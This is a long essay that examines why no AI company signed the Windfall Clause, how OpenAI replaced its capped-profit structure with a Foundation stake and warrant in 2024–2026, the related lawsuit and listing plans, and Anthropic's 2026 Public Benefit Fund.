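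In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe said that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had liked Bostrom's idea for some time but had not pursued it, mainly because they were unsure whether directors' duties allowed it. He researched the law as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that it was not a hard case. When the interviewer raised the objection that no firm with a realistic chance of a windfall would sign, O'Keefe answered, "if that's the case, then that's the case", and added that researchers could probably do little to change it.

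The public discussion stayed small. The EA Forum page on the Clause lists seven posts from 2020 to 2024, with 40 comments in total, 21 of them on the announcement of the report. The list omits Bridge's series on English law, and it includes nothing from 2021. In August 2022 O'Keefe posted Jan Leike's critique there and wrote that it had helped to inspire his newer work on "law-following AI", or AI systems designed to obey the law. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, the year after Bridge shelved his project.

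Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI around the start of 2021, so his critique is the closest thing to a response from inside a firm that might have signed, though he wrote only for himself. He objected that a firm could escape the Clause too easily, not that signing would cost too much.

### What firms stood to gain

A signatory could only lose money from the payments, so the case for signing depended on the goodwill, easier recruitment and lower political risk that O'Keefe and colleagues expected it to bring.

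Firms could earn goodwill without signing the Clause. Lévesque points out that the leading AI companies all profess to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind's stated mission, for example, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which doesn't commit it to pay anything. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that the Clause would stand out from such statements as a "convincing, costly signal". But they also argued that it would cost very little in expectation, and if the public sees the promise as cheap, it will give the firm little credit for making it. O'Keefe partly admitted this problem on the podcast when he joked that he would happily promise, on the spot, to give away 75% of any trillion dollars he came to earn.

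Recruitment looked like a more promising reason for firms to sign. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that enthusiasm among employees would be "a pretty big determinate" of whether firms adopted the Clause. AI researchers were scarce, and staff at Google and Microsoft had already protested against some uses of their work. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after thousands of its employees objected in 2018.

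Events supported the claim that staff had power. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. But no staff campaign for the Clause is known at any company. One likely reason is that AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares. At OpenAI, the employees' company held the largest of the capped claims on profits, so staff would have borne part of the cost of a promise to give profits away. The 2020 report treats employees as people who might accept lower pay to work for a generous firm and hardly considers them as owners.

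The most ambitious argument for signing concerned political risk. O'Keefe and colleagues reasoned that a firm could not expect to keep all its windfall profits, because mass unemployment and extreme inequality would create immense pressure to tax or seize them. If the Clause replaced a tax, the firm would improve its reputation at no extra cost. But in 2020–2024 governments were pressing AI companies mainly about other issues, including market power, safety and copyright, and a promise to donate part of a distant windfall would have been no defence. The US Justice Department, for example, sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020, and a judge ruled against the company in August 2024.

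### The uranium precedent

In 1946, the governor of the Belgian Congo declined an offer of uranium money from the mining company Union Minière. O'Keefe and colleagues put the offer at between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. Union Minière faced a much more definite threat of nationalisation than AI firms did. It had already made its fortune and knew which government it had to placate.

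The case is weak evidence that generosity protects a company. O'Keefe said in his 2019 talk that he did not think the episode had turned out well for the company. Belgian rule ended in 1960, and the independent Congolese government took over the company's mines at the start of 1967. Even if the governor had accepted the bargain, it would not have bound his successors. A firm that signs the Clause to avoid expropriation decades later runs the same risk, since it cannot know who will be in power by then.

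The case is more useful as evidence of what prompts a company to make an offer. None of Union Minière's circumstances applied to AI developers when the Clause appeared. OpenAI was losing money, Google's profits came from advertising, and no government was threatening to seize the proceeds of AI.

By 2026 the position was closer to that of 1946. In July, President Trump hinted at a public "contribution" from AI companies (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). According to *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, 2026), the Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Anthropic announced its share fund in October, shortly before its stock market listing.

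The timing suggests a difficulty with ex ante commitments. Firms offer to share their wealth when it is visible and somebody powerful wants part of it. Under the Clause, they would have committed earlier, when the promise had a low expected cost but there was hardly any pressure to make it.

### Testing the explanations

Several more specific explanations are possible, and they make different predictions.

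| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No contract or distributor existed | A firm wanted to sign and had nothing to sign | Firms wrote similar promises for themselves |
| Nobody asked | Firms signed other AI pledges when someone pressed them to | A firm refused a formal request |
| Promising alone was too costly | A firm offered to sign if its rivals did | Firms that did not need outside investors also stayed away |
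| Signing would look like a boast | Firms avoided talk of enormous profits | Firms talked about them openly |
| OpenAI already had a cap | OpenAI gave this as its reason | Firms without a cap did not sign either |
| Anthropic's founders preferred personal pledges | The founders considered a company pledge and rejected it | The company later made one as well |
| ChatGPT ended the cheap period | Firms lost interest after November 2022 | Firms had shown no interest before |

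Firms had no finished Clause to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues called their windfall function "a first attempt, not the commitment-ready form", and O'Keefe said on the podcast that he would be "very surprised" if it proved to be the right one. The three distributors existed only as sketches in an appendix. Bridge set out to examine the Clause in seven common-law jurisdictions. His *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* still listed questions to settle before anyone put the Clause into practice, and recommended paying an experienced barrister for an opinion.

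Leike thought that even a well-funded drafting effort would fall short. If lawyers spent $10 million drafting a contract to protect a $10 trillion windfall, a company trying to get out of it would have a million times that amount at stake. He doubted that any court had seen such an unequal dispute.

The missing contract explains why no firm signed the Clause of 2020, but not why none made a similar promise, since a willing firm could have written its own. OpenAI had done so in 2019 without a template. When Google filed for its stock market listing in 2004, it announced that it would give its foundation roughly 1% of its equity and profits, and it did so the next year. On the podcast, O'Keefe invited start-ups to combine features of such precedents into "a kind of pseudo-windfall clause". Anthropic started in 2021 and xAI in 2023, and either could have put such a clause into its founding documents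 before it had outside shareholders to persuade.

The explanation that nobody asked firms to sign has better support. From July 2023 the White House persuaded 16 companies to sign voluntary commitments on AI. It brought a finished text, and companies wanted to be on good terms with the White House. The eight commitments covered product safety, security and public trust, and none required a company to give up any profit. Firms may have signed because the commitments required little of them and no court could enforce them, so the episode does not show that they would have accepted a windfall clause. It does show that we can infer little about how a firm would answer a president from its failure to volunteer. The Clause had only O'Keefe's informal pitches, and the "generally positive" reaction to them may have been mere politeness.

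It is harder to assess how much a firm would lose by being the only one to sign. OpenAI's experience suggests that investors will accept a limit on their returns if the terms are good enough. Microsoft invested $13 billion under a cap, though the cap it obtained grew. Google and Microsoft should have had the least reason to fear losing investors, because they could pay for AI research out of their existing profits, yet neither signed. Signing would not have made a company's accounts look worse either, because under the international accounting standard IAS 37, a company need not disclose a possible debt if the chance of having to pay it is remote.

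Fear of rivals may still have been one reason. The race model in the previous section implies that a firm would be more willing to sign if every competitor did. A firm with no other objection could have shown this by offering to sign on that condition. There is no record of such an offer, but nobody had set up a way for firms to make one.

### Boasting and doubting

O'Keefe and colleagues worried that signing might sound like a boast. They used the term "Colossus Claim" for the idea that a signatory has a realistic chance of becoming a colossal company within a few decades. Critics might dismiss it as "hype and bluster", while politicians might take it seriously and watch the company more closely. On the podcast, O'Keefe compared the problem to Boeing announcing that if it ever built a Death Star, it would use it only for good, which would make people ask why Boeing was talking about Death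 Stars.

This would have been an odd worry for OpenAI, which had openly discussed extreme success when it announced its cap. It is more plausible for Google, which was defending itself against a monopoly case. Its lawyers probably would not have wanted a contract setting out what the company would do if it earned more than 1% of the world's output. This is a guess that no document from Google confirms.

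O'Keefe and colleagues replied that signing should suggest a firm does not expect windfall profits, since directors can sign most safely when they least expect to pay. This reply may reassure politicians, but the public could still find signing boastful, and investors could see it as a lack of confidence. A start-up that raises money on the hope of enormous returns cannot easily sign a pledge that implies its own board doubts them.

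### Explanations for one firm or one date

O'Keefe described OpenAI's cap as "similar in many ways" to the Clause, so OpenAI could reasonably have felt that it had already done its part. Signing the Clause as well would have given an outside distributor money that OpenAI's nonprofit expected to receive under the cap. This is a good explanation for OpenAI, but it cannot account for Google, Microsoft, Meta or Anthropic.

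Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A personal pledge is simpler than a corporate one because it needs no board vote and takes nothing from other shareholders. But there is no public evidence that the founders considered it as an alternative to the Clause, and the company's 2026 fund shows that they saw the two kinds of promise as compatible.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 cannot explain why no firm signed in the early years, when conditions were most favourable. The Clause had by then been public for almost three years without attracting a signatory. ChatGPT may have made a late success much less likely, in line with what the proposal's supporters had predicted. O'Keefe said in February 2020 that "the clock is ticking", since each passing year made the commitment more expensive. On the cost estimates given earlier, bringing the first payment forward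 from 41 years away to ten makes signing about 26 times as expensive. After ChatGPT, many investors and executives came to think that shorter dates were realistic.

### Whether the likely winners would ever sign

The reply to the Colossus Claim points to a more basic weakness in the Clause. If directors sign more readily when they expect not to pay, the Clause will tend to attract companies that are unlikely to earn a windfall and miss the one that does. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded this, writing that willingness to sign should be "negatively correlated" with a firm's chance of a windfall in the near future.

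A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that signing brings a firm $300 million worth of goodwill and other benefits, an invented figure. In the 2020 estimate, the payments would cost $64.9 billion in present value if the windfall were certain. The firm gains from signing as long as it puts its chance of a windfall below:

$300 million ÷ $64.9 billion = 0.46%

If the payments began in ten years instead of 41, they would cost about $1.7 trillion, and the limit would fall to 0.018%. Only a firm that saw almost no chance of a windfall would then sign.

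Suppose ten firms have a combined 1.9% chance of a windfall, and the payments are still 41 years away. If one firm has a 1% chance and the others have 0.1% each, the other nine sign and the leader refuses, so the Clause covers less than half of the total chance of a windfall. If nobody can yet tell the firms apart, each puts its own chance at 0.19%, all ten sign, and the Clause covers every possible winner among them. Those signatures stay binding if one firm later pulls ahead.

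On this reasoning, the selection problem means that firms must sign early, not that the scheme cannot work. O'Keefe and colleagues made this point in their conference paper, where they wanted the Clause in effect before any individual firm had "a serious prospect" of a windfall. But the selection problem does not explain why no firm signed. If it had been the main obstacle, companies with very little chance of a windfall should have signed, since the promise would have cost them almost nothing. Many small AI companies and older technology firms were in that position, and none of the major ones signed. Their absence suggests that signing offered almost no benefit, or that nobody had asked them, more than it suggests that the price was too high.

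The selection argument also assumes that directors put shareholders first. OpenAI's board did not have to, because it answered to a charity. OpenAI capped investors' returns while openly aiming to be first to build AGI. Founders who control their companies, or directors of a public benefit corporation, might sign because they expect to win and want to bind themselves. These exceptions are important because a firm that signs from conviction may be the one whose signature matters most.

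The Clause also would not have bound companies founded later, even if every AI developer had signed it when the report came out in February 2020. Anthropic, now one of the companies most likely to earn a windfall, did not exist then and would have owed nothing. Investors valued it at close to $1 trillion in 2026, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). Covering new developers would require each one to sign when it was founded, or existing signatories to refuse to invest in any that did not. An agreement among competitors to withhold money from a new rival would be much harder to defend under competition law than the Clause itself.

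## How OpenAI's profit cap was removed, 2024–2026

OpenAI was the only leading developer that had limited its investors' returns. Starting in late 2024, investors made new funding conditional on removing that limit, and on October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced investors' capped claims with ordinary shares.

### The investors' condition

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* traces the dispute to September 2024, when news broke that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board. That autumn OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company, in which investors could own shares and their profits had no cap, according to the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). Unlike money raised by selling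 shares, debt has to be repaid, and OpenAI was making heavy losses.

OpenAI published its first plan on December 27, 2024. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that the company's success would leave the nonprofit "well funded, better sustained, and in a stronger position for the mission". The plan did not mention the profit cap. In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might get a stake of about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation, but 9% at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then discussing with investors.

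The pressure grew with the next funding round. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, agreed to invest $40 billion, half of which depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap.

### Control kept, cap dropped

OpenAI could not restructure on its investors' terms alone, because state attorneys general regulate American charities. Those of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had authority over it, and both resisted the December plan. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two nonprofits, sent them an open letter opposing the plan.

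On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but that the profit cap would be removed. It attributed the decision to keep nonprofit control to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Altman wrote in a letter to employees that the "complex capped-profit structure" had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". Everyone would own stock instead. He also wrote that providing AI to everyone already required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

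Competition gives OpenAI little reason to remove a high cap, because the cap never takes effect if rivals keep the company's profits ordinary. SoftBank would hardly have made $20 billion conditional on removing a limit it never expected to reach. Altman's argument from competition fits the 2019 cap of 100 times better than the single-digit multiples OpenAI was offering by 2021, which could have limited returns even if the company was successful but far from dominant. The need for trillions also suggests that a cap would matter, since investors will supply that much only if they expect to get even more back.

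OpenAI also had to compete for investors with Anthropic and xAI, which had no cap. Investors who disliked OpenAI's terms could take their money to either rival. O'Keefe and colleagues had feared that signatories of the Windfall Clause would lose investors in the same way. OpenAI had raised $13 billion from Microsoft under a cap, but it now wanted several times as much.

Later in 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, and it signed a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft, whose consent it also needed. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring*, SoftBank's $20 billion would have been at risk if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of the year.

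### Who owned what afterwards

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI gives the ownership at closing, when the whole company was worth about $500 billion:

| Owner | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

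The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI said this would bring "significant additional equity" but did not say how much. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of the board announced that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning practical defences against the risks of AI.

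The Foundation did much better than the nonprofit would have done under the reported terms of January 2025. OpenAI's higher valuation explains only part of the increase from $30 billion to $130 billion. At a valuation of $500 billion, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion.

Critics compared the outcome with what the nonprofit had owned before. Transformer reported that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the company. Ebrahim pointed to Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California that became a for-profit company in 1992. Regulators there made it transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation. The precedent is imperfect because Health Net had no shareholders as a nonprofit, whereas OpenAI's investors already held large claims on its profits, and somebody had to honour those claims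 or buy them out.

The nonprofit also gave up the option of not selling AGI at all, which never had a price. It had that option under the old structure because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any AGI. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", though it recognised that keeping AGI under the nonprofit's governance would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

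### What the attorneys general required

The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, which OpenAI accepted in written agreements. Not For Private Gain judged the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the December plan. Its assessment covers both the main terms and the gaps in them:

| Subject | What the attorneys general required | What the terms left open |
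|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | On other matters, such as lobbying, directors may weigh profit against the mission |
| Release of models | A committee of the Foundation can halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits | An unpublished document from 2024 apparently defines some of the committee's powers |
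| Choice of directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | Shareholders can also dismiss some of them |
| Independence | Most directors must be independent | The company's own board decides who counts as independent |
| The 2018 Charter | The company must adopt it as its guiding principles | The Charter is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not bind the company legally |
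| Oversight | OpenAI must report publicly each year, meet the attorneys general regularly, and give 21 days' notice before reducing the Foundation's rights | The attorneys general must still decide whether to act on what they learn |

The Foundation's power over directors is less complete than OpenAI's description suggests. The Foundation does appoint every director and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI says, but the certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The other owners held 74% of the shares at closing, so about nine-tenths of their votes would be enough to dismiss directors against the Foundation's wishes. They could not choose the replacements, so a takeover by this route would be slow and uncertain.

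A more immediate weakness is that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. At first, the only Foundation director not on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The attorneys general required a second Foundation director from outside the company's board within a year. Directors who sit on both boards must put the mission first when they act for the Foundation, but in most decisions for the company they may weigh it against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could keep the two roles apart. If they failed, the Foundation would have little real control over the company.

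Ebrahim also found that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, which had earlier said that OpenAI would build AI that "safely benefits humanity". If directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety, they are harder to hold to account when the mission does not mention safety. The Charter partly fills the gap, because long-term safety is one of its principles.

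California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". The terms deal mainly with control, and the attorneys general restored much of the nonprofit's authority over safety but did not preserve its claim on extreme profits. None of the terms that Not For Private Gain describes kept a cap, guaranteed the Foundation a minimum percentage in future, or made OpenAI publish the size of the warrant.

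### The cap and the stake compared

How much that claim was worth depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. In the example used earlier for the capped company, investors could receive at most $200 billion in total, and the nonprofit got the rest. With a 26% stake, it gets 26 cents of every dollar from the start. If *T* is everything OpenAI ever pays out, in billions of dollars, the two arrangements are equally good for the nonprofit when:

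*T* − 200 = 0.26*T*, which means *T* = 200 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 270

| Total ever paid out | Nonprofit's money under the cap | Nonprofit's money from a 26% stake | Better for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | Nothing | $39 billion | Stake, by $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion | Equal |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion | Cap, by $540 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion | Cap, by $7.2 trillion |

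The stake therefore works as insurance, because the nonprofit gets something if OpenAI does only moderately well. In exchange, it gives up most of the money it would have received if OpenAI made the enormous profits the cap was designed for. Taylor emphasised the benefit of getting "major resources before AGI arrives". This is an advantage because the Foundation can sell shares or borrow against them long before OpenAI makes a profit, whereas a claim on residual profits pays nothing until OpenAI has paid every investor in full.

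Evidence from the 2026 trial allows a better estimate of the break-even point. According to Schizer, Musk's expert witness, capped claims came to $275 billion, of which about $6 billion belonged to the nonprofit. The remaining $269 billion puts the break-even point at about $364 billion, still well below OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the recapitalisation.

The provision that raised investors' caps by 20% a year can reverse the comparison. The next table shows its effect if it applied to the whole $200 billion and OpenAI paid out nothing in the meantime.

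| When OpenAI pays out | Investors' maximum | Break-even point | Nonprofit's money from $10 trillion: cap | Nonprofit's money from $10 trillion: stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $200 billion | $270 billion | $9.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| After 10 years | $1.24 trillion | $1.67 trillion | $8.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| After 20 years | $7.67 trillion | $10.4 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

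If the caps had grown for twenty years, the nonprofit would do slightly better with its shares than under the capped arrangement, even if OpenAI paid out $10 trillion. So people who say the nonprofit gave up trillions assume either that OpenAI would have paid out fairly soon or that the increase in the caps applied to only part of the claims. It remains unclear whether the increase applied to all of them.

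New investment also complicates the comparison. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026. If it had kept the cap and set it at a hypothetical five times those investors' money, it would have added $610 billion of claims ahead of the nonprofit. Under the new structure, the same investment reduced the Foundation's stake to about 21%. On those assumptions, the break-even point is about $1 trillion. At $10 trillion, the nonprofit would still have received far more under the cap, if investors had accepted it.

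The value of the residual depended on the spread of OpenAI's possible payouts as well as their average. Suppose one company is certain to pay out $500 billion, and another has an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing. Both pay out $500 billion on average, so a 26% stake in either is worth $130 billion on average. If investors' claims are fixed at $200 billion, the residual is worth an average of $300 billion in the safe company and $400 billion in the risky one, because the nonprofit receives everything above $200 billion but does not have to cover the shortfall if the company pays out less.

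A proper valuation would therefore need every investor's cap, the rule for its growth, the order of payment, and an estimate of the chance of extreme success. OpenAI never published the full terms of the caps, and the trial revealed some of them only after the exchange was complete. Nobody outside the negotiations can value the warrant the nonprofit received without knowing how many shares it covers. Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the stake and warrant together came close to the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up. Otherwise, it wrote, the exchange was "a loss for the public".

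### What the warrant could add

OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, and says the Foundation will receive more equity the further the share price rises above that price. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year, and would make the Foundation's original shares worth $1.3 trillion if it kept them all. The warrant therefore pays only if OpenAI has the kind of extreme success that the cap was meant for.

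The warrant's size determines whether it is a serious replacement for the residual. Suppose that OpenAI is worth $10 trillion in 2040, twenty times its value in October 2025, that it has issued no new shares, and that the warrant lets the Foundation buy a tenth of the company at ten times the 2025 price. The Foundation could then buy $1 trillion of shares for $500 billion, a gain of $500 billion. With its 26% stake, it would have $3.1 trillion. Under the old cap, with $200 billion of claims growing at 20% a year for 15 years, the nonprofit would have had $6.9 trillion. To match that, the gain from the warrant would have to be $4.3 trillion, or 43% of OpenAI's value.

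OpenAI says the stake and the warrant leave the Foundation "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. That gives little idea of the warrant's size, since Microsoft began with 27% and the Foundation with 26%, and a warrant that added two percentage points would make the claim true.

Not For Private Gain also objected that the warrant rewards speed. The Foundation is supposed to stop unsafe releases, but it stands to gain a great deal if the share price passes a target by a deadline. This might make its safety committee more willing to approve a model's release when caution would serve the public better.

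The danger depends partly on how the warrant measures the price. Not For Private Gain described the condition as a tenfold increase within 15 years, which suggests that the Foundation could collect as soon as the price had risen tenfold. But OpenAI wrote "after 15 years" and referred to the price "at expiration". If only the final price counts, delaying a model by six months in 2028 would probably cost the Foundation little, because the company would have twelve years to catch up. The temptation would be strongest near 2040, if the price were close to the target and the committee had doubts about an important release.

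The old arrangement had a similar flaw, because once the caps began to grow by 20% a year, the nonprofit's share of the company's value would fall unless the company grew at least as fast. Ordinary shares also reward growth, but without a deadline. The legal duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions is meant to override these incentives. Whether it does will depend on the directors, and the public cannot judge how strong the temptation is until OpenAI discloses how much the warrant might pay.

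### The Foundation's stake and giving in 2026

The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI has fallen while the value of its shares has risen. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on February 27, valued the stake at more than $180 billion, or about 25% of the company's $730 billion valuation before the new investment. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports the final size of the round. A $180 billion stake would be about 21% of the $852 billion valuation.

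OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion in a further funding round late in 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The round would reduce the Foundation's stake by only about a third of a percentage point. At that valuation, the Foundation's shares would be worth roughly $260 billion, twice as much as in October 2025. These percentages are estimates, and issuing new shares to employees would lower the Foundation's stake further.

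Such dilution is normal, and the Foundation gained from the rounds because new investors paid a higher price for their shares. But its share of any windfall shrinks with every round. If OpenAI one day pays out $10 trillion, the fall from 26% to 21% will have cost the Foundation about $500 billion.

The Foundation's grants have so far been tiny compared with its $130 billion stake. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations across the United States in December 2025. A second set of grants, worth $9.5 million, went to organisations that use AI in their work. Together, these grants equal 0.04% of the stake. The Foundation then committed another $50 million to the fund for 2026.

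In March 2026 the Foundation announced a much larger plan, to spend $1 billion that year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the money would go partly to protecting against AI's risks, such as biological threats, and partly to using AI in the life sciences. The Foundation has also named jobs and the economic effects of AI as a field for its grants. A billion dollars was about 0.6% of the value of its shares at the time. OpenAI gave no timetable when it announced the $25 billion commitment, which would take 25 years to fulfill at $1 billion a year.

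The Foundation has practical reasons to start slowly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* points out that much of its wealth exists only on paper, as shares in a private company. The Foundation also had to hire staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Trefethen, who ran a similar programme at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, joined to lead its health work.

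Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, is a more awkward choice to run the AI resilience programme, because OpenAI says the programme will support independent testing of AI models, and some of that testing could expose faults in OpenAI's own products. Not For Private Gain had warned of such conflicts before the appointment, giving the example of an unemployment programme that might teach people to use ChatGPT, which would also help the company. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of OpenAI's critics, asked the Chronicle whether this was "a true foundation" or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

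Under the cap, though, the nonprofit would probably have received no money from the business in these years. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company losing that much has no profits to pay out. The Foundation's shares already have a price, and even modest grants exceed what the residual would have provided by now.

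### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most direct threat to the new structure. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and his lawyers argued that these donations created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by turning to profit. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the October 2025 conversion.

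When the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that OpenAI had created its for-profit arm to support the nonprofit, with capped terms so that investors "couldn't make infinite profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer replied that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that the company would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk himself had wanted to form a for-profit company and own more than half of it.

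The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. On May 18 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal.

The judgment leaves the Foundation's stake, the warrant and the uncapped shares in place, but it is weak evidence that the exchange was fair. OpenAI's defence was that Musk had sued too late, which is irrelevant to whether 26% and a warrant were a fair exchange for the residual. Musk also objected to OpenAI's whole shift towards profit since 2019, so if a court had accepted his complaint in full, the capped company would have been as open to challenge as its successor. The attorneys general were better placed to question the terms on the public's behalf, but they had already agreed not to object.

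### The planned listing

The end of the cap also removed an obstacle to selling OpenAI shares to the public. On the day of the recapitalisation, Altman said that a public offering would probably be necessary to raise enough money. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document that American regulators review before a listing. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had not decided when to list.

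In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He said in an interview that OpenAI had a lot to do first, including "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Weak demand from investors may also have delayed the listing. By December, according to Radar Digital, OpenAI had moved it to the first half of 2027. OpenAI had also cut its current fund-raising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, of which it had received about $11 billion.

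Investors' conditions helped to end the cap in 2024 and 2025, and investors are now attaching similar conditions to their money. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's funding round in early 2026, but Bloomberg Government reports that $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Going public would make it much easier for the Foundation to turn shares into cash for grants, but it would also bring in many more shareholders with no particular attachment to the mission.

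It should also settle some of the open questions about the exchange. A company that lists in the United States normally has to describe any large warrants in its prospectus, so that buyers know how much their shares might be diluted. New investors and the public would then learn how much the Foundation stands to receive after a tenfold rise.

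## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund of October 2026

On October 18, 2026, a month before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to existing nonprofits and payments to "specific populations" as possible uses, and names AI's effects on workers as one problem the fund might address. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which was received in exchange for an older claim on profits, the fund did not replace an earlier claim, because Anthropic had never capped its investors' returns.

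### What Anthropic set aside

Anthropic described the transfer in its S-1, the registration statement it filed on October 26. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the filing, reports that Anthropic contributed 846,840,960 shares to a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. That was 5% of its fully diluted shares on June 30, a count that includes shares it would have to issue if staff and investors used all their options and similar rights.

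The fund holds Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote, and they generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. The fund can therefore sell its shares on the stock exchange.

At the offer price of $83, the fund's shares were worth $70.3 billion. They were worth $75.3 billion on November 20, when the stock closed at $88.91, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that the stock was about 45% above the offer price by December 4, which makes the fund's holding worth about $102 billion. The fund's stake has already fallen to roughly 4.5% of the company, however, because Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new shares in the offering and a private sale to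 seven companies (Anthropic, 2026).

The October 18 announcement made the 5% subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later Anthropic wrote that it had contributed the shares, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the S-1. It is unclear whether stockholders approved the transfer or Anthropic decided that it did not need their approval. Approval would not have been hard to get, because a private company can usually collect its main owners' consent in writing. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, still described the 5% as a plan in late November. The S-1 is better evidence that the transfer took place, since a company is legally liable for false statements in it.

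The transfer changed less than one might expect from its size, because Anthropic owns the LLC outright and so in effect holds these shares in itself. Anthropic does not count them as outstanding in its accounts. If it paid a dividend, the fund's part would pass from the parent company to its own subsidiary. Other shareholders give up value only when the fund donates the shares, or sells them and gives away the money.

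### How the stake could grow

Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company's shares each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the offer price. Anthropic (2026) set that price at $83, so the first milestone is $124.50 and the second is $186.75. To prevent a brief spike from counting, the closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. The average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it.

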